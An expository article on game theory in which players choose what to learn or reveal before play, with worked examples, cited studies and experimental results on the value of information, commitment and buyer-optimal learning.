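# Choosing how much to know and to reveal before a game is played

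## Games with a stage for choosing information

Game theory studies situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Its standard models take the players' knowledge as given. For example, a bidder already has an estimate of a painting's value, and a firm already knows its costs. But people and firms also choose what to know and how much others will know about them. A manufacturer decides whether to commission a market study before it sets its output, and a seller decides whether to let an inspector examine the goods. Economists have modelled such decisions since at least the late 1970s, for auctions, contracts, stock exchanges and markets with few sellers. The models have an information stage, in which the players determine what they will be able to observe, and an action stage, in which they observe it and act.

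A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is pure if no player randomises and mixed if at least one does. In Matching Pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match and the other if they differ. The game has no pure equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by turning his coin over. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

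### A report on demand

Suppose a firm must build a large plant or a small one. Demand will be high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6. The firm earns 1 if the plant suits demand and 0 otherwise. Demand is the *state*, the uncertain fact on which payoffs depend. Before building, the firm reads a consultant's report, which is a *signal*. The report is "good" with probability 0.75 when demand is high and 0.25 when demand is low; otherwise it is "bad". The probabilities of each report given demand make up an *information structure*. With several players, it gives the probability of each combination of signals in each state.

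The firm uses Bayes' rule to turn the signal into a *posterior*, its belief after reading the report. A good report coincides with high demand with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and with low demand with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The probability of high demand is therefore 0.30/0.45, or two thirds, after a good report and 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, after a bad one. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each report arrives (45 and 55 per cent), is 0.4, which was the firm's initial belief. The average posterior equals the initial belief for every signal. Liang (2022) gives the intuition in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that anyone who expects more information to change his mind should have changed it already.

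Without the report, the firm builds small and earns 0.6 on average. With the report, it builds large after good news and small after bad news. It is then right three times in four and earns 0.75 on average. The value of the information is the difference, 0.15.

### Garbling and Blackwell's order

If a clerk reverses the report with probability r, regardless of demand, the result is a *garbling*, a signal made from another signal by adding randomness unrelated to the state. The report's accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − r/2, and r can measure *opacity*, the degree of garbling.

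| Opacity r | Accuracy of the report | Belief in high demand after "good" | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At r = 0.4, the report still shifts the firm's belief from 0.40 to 0.45, but never far enough to change which plant it builds, so the report has no value to the firm.

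The payoff column never rises as opacity grows, and this holds in general. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a signal is more informative than any garbling of it, meaning at least as useful in every decision problem. Whoever holds the clean report can garble it himself, so he can do anything that the holder of the garbled report can do. The converse is harder to prove. If one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he gave a proof of the equivalence that also covers signals with infinitely many outcomes.

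Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this order. If demand can be high, medium or low, one report might reveal only whether it is high and another only whether it is low. Neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the decision.

Blackwell's result means that a lone decision-maker is never worse off with a better signal if the signal is free. A signal with a price can be worth less than it costs, and in a game, knowing more can hurt a player because the others may respond to what he knows.

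### The two stages

*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) describes the two-stage game in a form that covers most cases. The base game consists of players i, states θ with known prior probabilities, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs uᵢ(a, θ) that depend on everyone's actions a and on the state. An information technology lists the signals each player could obtain and the cost Cᵢ of each. At least one signal is free, perhaps an empty one.

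1. Chance draws the state, and no player sees it.
2. Each player chooses a signal ξᵢ from his list and pays Cᵢ(ξᵢ).
3. Each player sees what his signal shows and updates his belief.
4. The players act, and payoffs follow.

A strategy now specifies which signal to buy and what to do after each result it could give. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises the expected value of uᵢ(a, θ) − Cᵢ(ξᵢ), given the other players' strategies. A game with fixed information is the special case in which each player's list contains only one signal, which is free. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) uses the same sequence of moves for two players who are unsure of their own payoffs.

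Separating the base game from the players' information lets an economist change one while holding the other fixed. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) does this for two firms deciding whether to enter a market. It keeps the payoffs the same and varies what the firms know about the random part of those payoffs. In one version each firm knows only the random part of its own payoff, and in another neither firm knows the random part of either payoff.

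The scheme also fits a player who wants to reveal something. He then chooses the information structure through which others will see him.

### Four distinctions

A firm that publicly commissions a marketing study makes an *overt* choice, because its competitors know before they act that it will have the study, though not what the study found. If it buys the same study quietly, the choice is *covert*, and rivals can only guess at it. (Hurkens and Vulkan (1999), in *Endogenous Information Structures*, call overt acquisition "private" and covert acquisition "secret".) An overt purchase can change what rivals do, and a firm may make it for that reason alone. Hauk and Hurkens (2001), in *Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and found that they acquire less information when they acquire it covertly. Policy based on the overt model therefore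 sets taxes on research too high or subsidies too low. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) makes the same distinction for senders of information, according to whether the receiver learns the sender's information structure before acting.

When a player chooses whether to reveal information also matters. Before sitting an exam, a student may authorise the examination board to send her mark to a university, whatever it turns out to be. This is an *ex ante* choice, made before she knows anything private. Or she may see her mark first and then decide whether to forward it, which is an *interim* choice. In the second case, the university can draw conclusions from not receiving a mark.

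Signals can be public or private. A farmer who hears the weather forecast on the radio knows that his neighbours heard it too, and can guess what they will plant. If he gets the forecast from a friend by telephone instead, he learns about the weather but little about his neighbours. Whether a signal is public is separate from whether the choice of it is overt. Gendron-Saulnier and Gordon give conditions under which players who pick their own sources end up with public or with private information. The outcome may be inefficient, and letting everyone see which sources the others picked, but not their contents, may restore efficiency.

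Finally, a signal may concern the state or another player. A used-car buyer who pays a mechanic to inspect the car learns about the state. A builder who sees a competitor's sealed bid learns an action. If he sees the competitor's pricing manual instead, he learns a strategy, which is a rule for what to bid on any job. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), players pay for perfectly accurate information about the opponent's choice, but it does not always arrive.

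### Given information and chosen information

Many economic models leave out the information stage and simply endow each player with some knowledge. Vulkan and Hurkens (2006), in *Endogenous Private Information Structures*, asked when this simplification gives the same predictions. For Nash equilibrium, the predictions carry over in one direction. Any equilibrium of the game with information acquisition induces an equilibrium of the game in which the players hold that same information from the start. If it did not, some player could gain by acting differently in the game with fixed information. He could then acquire his usual information in the game with acquisition and make the same change there for the same gain, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium of that game.

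Games in which players move in turn call for a stricter concept, *sequential equilibrium*. Each player's plan must be best, given reasonable beliefs, at every point he might reach, including points that equilibrium play never reaches. Under this concept, the equivalence needs extra conditions. In their 1999 working paper, Hurkens and Vulkan show that it holds for covert acquisition when actions are simultaneous, since nobody can revise his beliefs about a rival before acting. Their example of an expert and a partner shows that it can fail when players move in turn.

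The expert can learn which of two projects is sound. If he invests alone, he earns 1 for picking the right project and loses 3 for picking the wrong one. He can instead offer the partner a joint venture. If the partner accepts and the expert picks correctly, both earn 3. If the partner accepts but the expert is uninformed, he would rather take a safe option that gives him 2 and costs the partner 0.5. When everyone knows that the expert is informed, he makes the offer, the partner accepts, and each earns 3. When he becomes informed covertly, there is also a second equilibrium, in which he learns the truth but invests alone for a payoff of 1 because the partner would reject any offer. No offer is made in this equilibrium, but the partner would take one as a sign that the expert is probably uninformed, and rejecting it is right if the probability that he is uninformed is at least 6/7. The working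 paper's introduction describes such behaviour as not even a Nash equilibrium of the fixed game. This is too strong for this example, because neither player could gain by deviating alone, and the 2006 result is the reliable one.

Conversely, whether an equilibrium of a game with fixed information remains one when players must acquire that information depends on its cost. Hurkens and Vulkan can reproduce any sequential equilibrium of the fixed game if they can make the required information free. Even a small cost can prevent this. Suppose a leader and a follower sell the same good, at a price of 20 minus total output in good years and 12 minus total output in bad ones. If both know which kind of year it is, the leader produces 10 in a good year and 6 in a bad one. If this information costs anything, the follower stops buying it, since the leader's output reveals the same thing. The leader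 then gains by producing 6 in a good year, because the follower takes the year for a bad one and produces only 3, and the leader earns 66 instead of 50. For its output to remain a reliable guide, the leader has to cut production in bad years to about 4.2 or less, which makes imitating that output in a good year unprofitable.

Acquiring information overtly removes some equilibria that exist when the information is simply given. In another of Hurkens and Vulkan's examples, a player who stays ignorant can count on a payoff of about 4.9. If she is informed, there are three equilibria, and only one gives her more than that (about 8.8). When her rival sees her choose to learn, he can infer that she expects this equilibrium, so the other two cannot occur after she makes that choice.

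Denti and Ravid study this question when players acquire information covertly, can buy any coarser version of an available signal, and always pay more for more information. Choosing information then adds one constraint on behaviour, that a player never pays to distinguish two situations in which the same action would be optimal. For almost all payoffs, this constraint rules out essentially nothing, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether players were given their information or bought it. Denti and Ravid warn that the exceptions include auctions and oligopolies. Welfare differs even when behaviour is the same, because players who buy information may spend everything they gain from it.

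### What it means for an equilibrium to need noise

Suppose the firm with the consultant's report has a rival, who can't see the plant when deciding whether to enter the market. The rival gains 1 by entering against a small plant and loses 2 by entering against a large one. If the clerk reverses fewer than 30 per cent of reports, the firm builds large after good news, which comes nearly half the time, so the rival stays out. Only when the firm's information is worse than this, with r at 0.3 or above, is there an equilibrium in which the firm ignores the report and builds small, and the rival enters.

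In general, let λ measure opacity, with zero for the most precise signal available. For a given property, such as "the rival enters", let S be the set of λ at which the game has an equilibrium with that property. There is a *minimum noise requirement* if S is not empty and its greatest lower bound is above zero. In the example, S runs from 0.3 to 0.5, so the bound is 0.3. The definition has to specify a property because a game with finitely many actions and signals always has some Nash equilibrium, with or without noise.

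Weaker claims are easy to mistake for this one. If the equilibrium exists at every positive λ but not at zero, it requires some noise but no minimum amount. In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) orders signals by successive garblings and lets the players choose λ jointly before play. Under his conditions, they choose a level strictly above the lowest one, but he computes no threshold. Noise is useful but unnecessary if the equilibrium exists at λ = 0 and yields higher payoffs at some positive λ. It is destructive if the equilibrium exists at λ = 0 and disappears as λ rises.

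Noise in a signal also creates different incentives from randomness in behaviour, even where the two look the same from outside. A firm that follows a report which the clerk reverses one time in five builds the wrong plant exactly as often as a firm that gets the clean report and reverses its own decision one time in five. The first firm cannot undo the clerk's errors. After good news, the second believes demand is high with probability two thirds and loses a third of a unit on average by building small, so it would stop doing so unless something bound it to continue. A player randomises willingly only when his options are equally good, as in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. The randomness he keeps in his own choice is his *residual unpredictability*, and a minimum noise requirement can apply to it just as it can to opacity. An opponent who reads his strategy in Matching Pennies gains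 nothing, because heads and tails are equally likely, but one who glimpses the coin itself wins unless something blurs the view.

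## Why a player may choose to know less

Someone who decides alone can safely ignore a free signal, but in a game, ignoring it may not protect a player, because others have already changed what they do in response to his having it.

### News that arrives before insurance

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, pointed out that people who dislike risk may pay to keep a fact hidden until they have traded. Suppose half the farmers in a region work hill land, which yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. The other half work valley land, which yields 100 sacks in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, when it floods. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with, so 50 sacks for certain give him a utility of about 7.07, while an even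 chance of 100 or nothing gives him an expected utility of 5.

Before the season, each hill farmer promises a valley farmer 50 sacks if the year is wet, in return for 50 if it is dry. Everyone then has 50 sacks in either kind of year. But suppose the weather office announces which kind of year it will be before anyone has traded. If the year will be wet, a promise of corn in a dry year is worthless, and the valley farmers have nothing else to offer. Nobody trades, and every farmer is left with 100 sacks or none. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is 5, the same as he would get from 25 sacks for certain. He would therefore give up as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

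A less accurate forecast does less damage. If the forecast is right with probability q, a promise of corn in the forecast weather trades at q, and a promise of corn in the other weather trades at 1 − q. A farmer whose land suits the forecast weather can then secure 100q sacks whatever the weather, and the other farmers can secure 100(1 − q).

| Accuracy of the forecast | Sacks if it favours the farmer's land | Sacks if it does not | Expected utility |
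|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 6.83 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 6.32 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |

Each forecast in the table is a garbling of the one below it, and every farmer prefers the garbled forecast. This preference reverses Blackwell's ranking for a lone decision-maker.

The forecast does no harm if the farmers hear it after they trade, because they have already insured each other. Hirshleifer thought this order the more reasonable assumption. If the forecast comes before they trade but they can still change what they plant, it also raises output, which offsets some or all of the loss. Regulators weigh similar effects when they decide whether to publish individual banks' losses.

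In Hirshleifer's own numerical example, the traders are all alike, so they have no reason to insure each other. Each will have 200 units of corn in one state, which has probability 0.6, and 80 in the other. A trader who alone learns the state in advance raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. His entire gain comes from people who do not know he is informed and still pay the old price for his claims on the state that will not occur. If everybody learns the state, prices change at once and expected utility stays at 9.54.

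### A partner who knows too much

The same thing can happen when only one player learns something. Suppose gold is equally likely to lie under the north or the south half of a prospector's claim. An investor decides whether to pay for the digging. If she pays, the prospector can dig up the whole claim and share the gold, which gives each of them 2. Or he can secretly dig up one half and keep what he finds, which leaves her with nothing and gives him 3 if he picks the right half and nothing if he picks the wrong one. If she does not pay, she keeps 1 and he gets nothing.

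A prospector who does not know where the gold is expects 1.5 from digging in secret and 2 from sharing with an investor, so he prefers to share. The investor can count on this, so she invests and also gets 2. If he has seen a geological survey that shows where the gold is, he would make 3 by digging in secret, so an investor who knows that he has seen it keeps her money. The free and accurate survey lowers the prospector's payoff from 2 to 0 and the investor's from 2 to 1. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which some change can leave all players with less information and higher expected payoffs.

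A survey does no harm if it is unreliable enough. If a clerk reverses its result with probability r, the prospector expects 3(1 − r) from digging in secret. Sharing is at least as good when r is one third or more, so an equilibrium in which the investor pays requires at least that much noise.

All this assumes that the investor can see whether the prospector has the survey. Suppose instead that the prospector can look at it secretly. If she paid, he would then gain by looking, so she expects him to look and does not pay. Staying ignorant does not help him if he cannot prove it.

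*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner, Zamir and colleagues, 1997) constructs games in which giving one player information benefits both players, only that player, or only the other, and games in which it hurts both. Some of these are coordination games, where one would expect shared information to help. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) shows that if a single combination of payoffs is best for every player at once, more information allows an equilibrium at least as good for everyone as any equilibrium with less. If no such combination exists, one can construct a game with the same feasible payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information.

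### Holding the other player's behaviour fixed

Giving the prospector the survey in full view of the investor changes both what he knows and what the investor knows about him. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that comparing the equilibria of two separate games confuses these two changes. He proposed placing both situations inside one larger game, and proved that a player in that game cannot be worse off in equilibrium when his information improves and no one else's does.

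To apply this to the gold claim, suppose the prospector receives the survey with probability h. The investor knows h but not whether he received the survey. If she pays, she gets 2 from an uninformed prospector and nothing from an informed one, so she expects 2(1 − h) and pays if h is at most one half. The prospector then gets 3 with the survey and 2 without it. If h is above one half, she keeps her money and he gets nothing in either case. He never does worse with the survey than without it, whatever the value of h, because the investor cannot tell the two cases apart and so treats them alike, and an informed prospector could always act as if he knew nothing.

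Neyman's argument attributes the harm of knowing more to the other player's reaction, but a player may still have good reason to avoid information. Before the chance move, the prospector's expected payoff is 2 + h if h is at most one half, and zero if h is higher. If he could choose h publicly, he would choose one half, because he wants to be informed as often as the investor will tolerate. His expected payoff would then be 2.5.

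### Games in which one player's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, information never hurts the player who receives it, even if his opponent knows that he has it. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, use the fact that such a game has only one equilibrium payoff, called its value, which is the most that a player can guarantee himself whatever his opponent does. A player with extra information can still use every strategy he had before, so his guarantee cannot fall. The prospector had no such protection, because the investor walked away for her own benefit and this hurt him.

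For example, suppose a coin worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A guard, who does not know which, locks one of the boxes. At the same time, a seeker picks a box to open, and he wins the coin from the guard if it is there and the box is unlocked. If he does not know where the coin is, he wins a quarter of the time. If he knows, he always picks the right box and wins half the time, and the guard cannot lower this even if she knows that he knows where the coin is.

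The value of the information can shrink if they play repeatedly. Suppose the coin stays in the same box, and the guard sees which box the seeker picks each time but not whether he wins. If he keeps picking the box with the coin, she soon starts locking it. Let p be the probability that the coin is in the left box, and let u(p) be the value of one round when neither player knows more than p. Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player's average payoff over a very long game is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Lehrer and Rosenberg build on this theorem. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so with p at one half the seeker averages a quarter, the same as he would without knowing where the coin is.

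Lehrer and Rosenberg proved that Blackwell's equivalence holds in these repeated games, provided that only one player receives information. Bassan and colleagues add that the guarantee requires the players to start from the same beliefs about the state. A player can choose to refuse information if those beliefs differ even slightly, or if the players' interests are even slightly less than strictly opposed.

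### Committing not to look

If information would weaken a player's position, he may want others to see that he cannot learn it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom to act, as long as the other side sees him do it. For example, if a buyer binds himself to pay no more than a stated sum, the seller must accept that sum or lose the sale. A player can gain in the same way by giving up his ability to receive messages. A threat works only if its target hears it, so there is no point in threatening someone who is known to be out of reach.

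Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people see the advantage of knowing less. Two players, A and B, divide 100 points. A demands some number of points, and then B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he demanded; otherwise both get nothing. If B sees A's demand before making his own, A can demand 99, and B does best to take the last point. If B cannot see it, the game is equivalent to one in which they move at the same time. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then an equilibrium, and 50 each is the natural one to expect. B should therefore commit to not looking, if A will know about the commitment.

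The experiment took place in Copenhagen in 2006 with 254 participants, who kept the same role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each. There were four versions:

- In the benchmark version, B always saw A's demand.
- In the commitment version, B first chose whether he would see it, and A learned of this choice before making a demand.
- In the unobserved version, B also chose first, but A did not learn what he had chosen.
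- In the version without commitment, B chose whether to look after A had made the demand.

In the commitment version, more than 60 per cent of the B players chose to see the demand at first. The share fell steadily to below 15 per cent by the last rounds, and averaged 29.3 per cent. When A could not observe the choice, B had no reason to stay ignorant. On average, 81.8 per cent of B players looked at the demand in the unobserved version, and 88.8 per cent did in the version without commitment.

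| Version and B's choice | A's average demand | B's average demand | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, B does not look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Commitment, B looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Unobserved, B does not look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Unobserved, B looks | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Refusing to look raised B's earnings by about 15 points when A knew about it and lowered them by about 12 when A did not. When A knew, A asked for exactly half nine times out of ten. When A did not know, A kept asking for about 60. B could not see this and asked for about half, so their demands often added up to more than 100.

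A demanded much less than in the equilibrium in which A takes nearly everything. B players often punished high demands by asking for too much, which left both with nothing. In the commitment version, 93 per cent of pairs reached agreement when B did not look and 76 per cent when he did. So A earned almost the same in both cases, and B lost far less by looking than the roughly 50 points he would lose in equilibrium.

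Poulsen attributes the slow learning to a habit of treating information as good, which people bring from everyday decisions and have to unlearn. The data fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation. B can see the advantage of looking by thinking only about his own next move, but to see the advantage of not looking he has to predict that A will ask for less, which may take him several rounds to find out. *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) likewise concludes that subjects learn not to look only after substantial time.

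Participants in a more recent experiment showed better understanding. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant choose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they were about to play. Each participant was told the partner's choice before the game began. Participants recognised that giving up the information could make the partner more cooperative, and their choices fitted the predictions for rational players. This result does not contradict Poulsen's, because these participants gave up knowledge of the state (which game they were playing), whereas Poulsen's subjects gave up knowledge of an action.

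### A buyer whose ignorance lowers the price

In the experiments, players could only look or not look. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, let a player choose any signal. A buyer does not know what a good is worth to her. She picks a free signal about its value. A seller then names a price, which she can accept or refuse. The seller knows which signal she chose but not what she learned from it. Suppose the value v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs the seller nothing. Trade is then always worthwhile, and its average value is 1/2.

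If the buyer learns nothing, she will pay up to 1/2 for the good, so the seller charges 1/2 and takes the whole surplus. If she learns her value v exactly, she buys at a price p with probability 1 − p. The seller's profit, p(1 − p), is highest at a price of 1/2, where he earns 1/4. The buyer's average surplus is then 1/8, and another 1/8 is lost because she refuses the good whenever it is worth less than 1/2 to her. A signal between these extremes gives her a much larger average surplus.

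The buyer buys whenever her estimate s of the value is at least the price p, so a signal matters only through the estimate it gives her. Suppose the seller's highest profit with some signal is π. Then the probability that s is at least p cannot exceed π/p at any price p, or he could earn more than π by charging that price. The buyer's surplus is at most 1/2 − π, because trade creates no more than 1/2. She gets all of this if the price is π and she always buys.

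A signal achieves this if the probability that s is at least p is π/p for every price from π up to some highest estimate B. Demand is then *unit-elastic*, meaning that each small percentage rise in price loses the same percentage of sales. The seller earns π at every price in the range, so he is willing to charge the lowest one. Roesler and Szentes show that any signal that gives the seller π can be replaced by one of this form that is no more informative and at least as good for the buyer. The remaining step is to find the smallest possible π.

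Two conditions limit how small π can be. The estimates must average 1/2, like the values themselves:

π + π ln(B/π) = 1/2.

The estimates also cannot be more spread out than the values. This requires, for every x from π to B,

x − π − π ln(x/π) ≤ x²/2.

The left side is the area under the cumulative distribution of the estimates up to x, and the right side is the same area for the values. At the smallest possible π, the two sides are equal at a single point x. Their slopes must also be equal there, so 1 − π/x = x, or π = x(1 − x). Substituting this into the condition gives

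x = −2(1 − x) ln(1 − x),

with the solution x ≈ 0.715. It follows that π ≈ 0.2037 and B ≈ 0.87.

The buyer's estimate therefore lies between 0.20 and 0.87, and is exactly 0.87 about 23 per cent of the time. The seller charges 0.2037 and the buyer always buys. Her average surplus is 0.296, more than twice what she gets with full information. The seller earns 0.2037 instead of 0.25, and Roesler and Szentes prove that no signal the buyer could choose would reduce his profit further.

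The buyer accepts the price of 0.2037 whatever her estimate of the good's value, even though the good is worth less than that to her about a fifth of the time. Her knowledge matters because it would affect whether she buys at other prices. If the seller charged 0.40, she would refuse about half the time, and he would earn no more than he does at 0.2037.

The seller is indifferent between all prices from 0.20 to 0.87, and the analysis assumes that he picks the best one for the buyer. She can do almost as well without this assumption if she breaks the tie by choosing a signal that merges all estimates below 0.22 into a single estimate of about 0.212. The seller can then earn 0.212 by charging that price and at most 0.2037 by charging more, so he charges 0.212 and she still gets about 0.288.

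### When the seller cannot see what the buyer chose to learn

The buyer's low price depends on the seller knowing which signal she chose. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) removes this assumption. The buyer chooses her signal secretly, and the seller sets a price without seeing the signal or its result. In equilibrium, the buyer's signal must now also be the best choice for her given the prices she expects.

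The outcome at 0.2037 fails this test. A buyer who expects that price and can learn for free would find out whether the good is worth less than 0.2037 to her, and refuse it if so. When learning is free, a signal is a best response to a known price only if it always distinguishes values above the price from values below it. Ravid and colleagues call a price *separating* when the signal does this.

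There are still many equilibria when learning is free. In the best, the buyer learns her value exactly and the price is 1/2. In the worst, she uses the same signal that was best for her when the seller could see it. That signal has one separating price within its range, at x ≈ 0.715, where the two sides of the spread condition are equal. The seller is willing to charge 0.715 because he earns 0.2037 at every price in the range. The buyer has no reason to learn more because she already knows whether the good is worth more than that price. She buys only 28 per cent of the time, and her average surplus is about 0.04.

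| What the buyer learns | Does the seller see her choice? | Price | Probability of trade | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Her exact value | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| The buyer-optimal signal | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.296 |
| The same signal, worst equilibrium | No | 0.715 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

When learning is free, every equilibrium has a price between 0.50 and 0.715, and both buyer and seller do better when the price is lower. Ravid and colleagues prove that if learning has any cost, however small, the outcome is close to the worst of these equilibria. They assume that more information always costs more, including at the margin. With free learning, one might expect the players to settle on the best equilibrium, since learning everything is then never a mistake.

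1. If the buyer expected one particular price, she would pay for no more than a signal with two results, one that leads her to buy and one that leads her to refuse. Any further detail would cost money without changing her decision.
2. No such signal can be part of an equilibrium. The seller would charge her either the lower or the higher of her two estimates. At the lower one she always buys, so she has paid for a signal that she does not use. At the higher one she either refuses or pays exactly what she expects the good to be worth, and so gains nothing from it. If she learns anything in equilibrium, then, the seller's price must be random.
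3. The seller's possible prices must leave no gap between her possible estimates. If he never charged a price between two of them, she could merge the two, pay less for the signal, and lose nothing in trade. The prices and the estimates therefore cover the same interval.
4. The seller randomises only if he earns the same at every price in that interval. The probability that her estimate is at least p must then be π/p, so demand is unit-elastic, as it was when the seller could see her choice.
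5. As the cost shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach an equilibrium of the game with free learning in which demand is still unit-elastic. The price there must be separating. For any π above 0.2037, the spread condition holds with room to spare throughout the interval, so no price in it is separating, and a buyer who could learn for free would want to learn more. This leaves only the signal with π equal to 0.2037 and the price of 0.715.

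The argument relies on only the buyer being able to learn. In coordination games where all players can learn about the same uncertainty, they always learn everything if information is free.

In an example from Ravid and colleagues, a signal costs κ times the variance of the estimates it produces. At κ = 1, the buyer's estimates run from about 0.23 to 0.73, and every price in that range is equally likely. The range widens as κ falls, until κ reaches about 0.75 and she chooses the signal with π = 0.2037. Below that κ, she learns no more and only the prices change. At κ = 0.37, the seller charges 0.715 about half the time and otherwise picks a price at random from the whole range. As κ approaches zero, he almost always charges 0.715.

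By the same figures, the buyer's payoff after paying for her signal falls from about 0.07 at κ = 1 to about 0.04 as learning becomes free, so cheaper information makes her worse off over this range.

The losses can be larger if the good is costly to make. Suppose it costs the seller 0.5, which is also the buyer's average value. If she knew her value exactly, he would charge 0.75, she would buy a quarter of the time, and both would gain. If learning costs her even a little and the seller can't see how much she learns, she learns nothing and they never trade. For any distribution of values, the seller's profit falls to its minimum as the cost of learning approaches zero. The buyer also ends up in her worst equilibrium, provided the distribution satisfies a regularity condition, as the uniform distribution does.

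Whether the buyer wants to prove that she is informed or partly ignorant therefore depends on her alternatives. If she can choose any signal in public, she does best by showing that she is partly ignorant. If the seller would otherwise assume that she has learned only what was worth paying for, she gains by showing that she already knows everything, which raises her surplus from 0.04 to 0.125. Ravid and colleagues suggest that experienced traders may get better terms than novices for this reason, even where the information is easy to obtain. They cite a 2018 finding by O'Hara and others that frequent traders got better prices than occasional ones for the same bond on the same day. But dealers may give better prices to customers they want to keep, so the finding is only weak evidence for the theory.

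## Paying to learn about a shared uncertainty

In the pricing examples, only the buyer could learn anything. When many people can learn about the same thing and each cares what the others do, a signal's value to one person depends on how well informed the others are.

### What a signal is worth when others have one too

Economists often study this in a game called the *beauty contest*. The name comes from Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that most other readers would pick. Suppose many small shops each set a price. Let s be the strength of demand and ā the average price, both measured as deviations from what everyone expected. Each shop wants its price to be close to a target of

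(1 − w)s + wā

and loses the square of the distance between them. The weight w is less than 1. If it is positive, prices are *strategic complements*, because a shop wants to charge more when others do. If it is negative, actions are *strategic substitutes*. For example, a farm may want to plant less when other farms plant more.

Before setting its price, each shop can buy a private signal, which equals s plus an error that is independent of the other shops' errors. The signal's precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Demand and the errors are normally distributed, and demand has a variance of 1.

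Suppose the other shops have signals of precision Q and each sets a price of g times its signal. Their errors cancel out in the average, so ā = gs, and the target is Ks, where K = 1 − w + wg. A shop whose own signal x has precision q estimates demand at xq/(1 + q), so it charges K times that. In equilibrium all shops do the same, which requires g = KQ/(1 + Q). Solving for g gives

g = (1 − w)Q / [1 + (1 − w)Q].

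If w is one half and Q is 1, each shop puts a weight of one third on its signal. The weight would be one half if the shop only wanted to estimate demand, but it also takes account of the other shops' prices, which follow demand only partly.

The shop's expected loss is K²/(1 + q), so the value of extra precision is proportional to K². K rises with the precision of the other shops' signals when w is positive and falls with it when w is negative. The table shows what a signal of precision 1 is worth to a player who would otherwise have none.

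| Precision of others' signals | Complements (w = 0.5) | No interaction (w = 0) | Substitutes (w = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, proved that for any mixture of public and private signals, players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, and players who want to act differently want to know different things. For example, a farmer who wants to plant less when his neighbours plant more has little use for their information about demand. If they are well informed, they plant more when demand is high. High demand is a reason for him to plant more, but their planting is a reason to plant less, so his best choice hardly varies.

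The rule depends on the quadratic payoffs. In *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, Szkup and Trevino studied investments that succeed only if enough people invest. More precise information helps these investors only by keeping them from investing in a failure or staying out of a success. Investors still want to do what others do, but under some conditions an investor buys less information when others buy more.

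### Why public signals can have many equilibria

Suppose precision costs 0.04 per unit and w is one half. A shop buys 1.5 units if the others have no information, and 4 units if they have perfect information. Its purchase rises with theirs, but much more slowly, so there is only one level at which everyone buys the same amount. At that level, the cost of another unit equals its value:

0.04 = [(1 − w) / (1 + (1 − w)Q)]²,

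which gives Q = 3. Without any interaction between shops, Q would be 4. The shops buy less because they know that the others are imperfectly informed, and prices then follow demand less closely.

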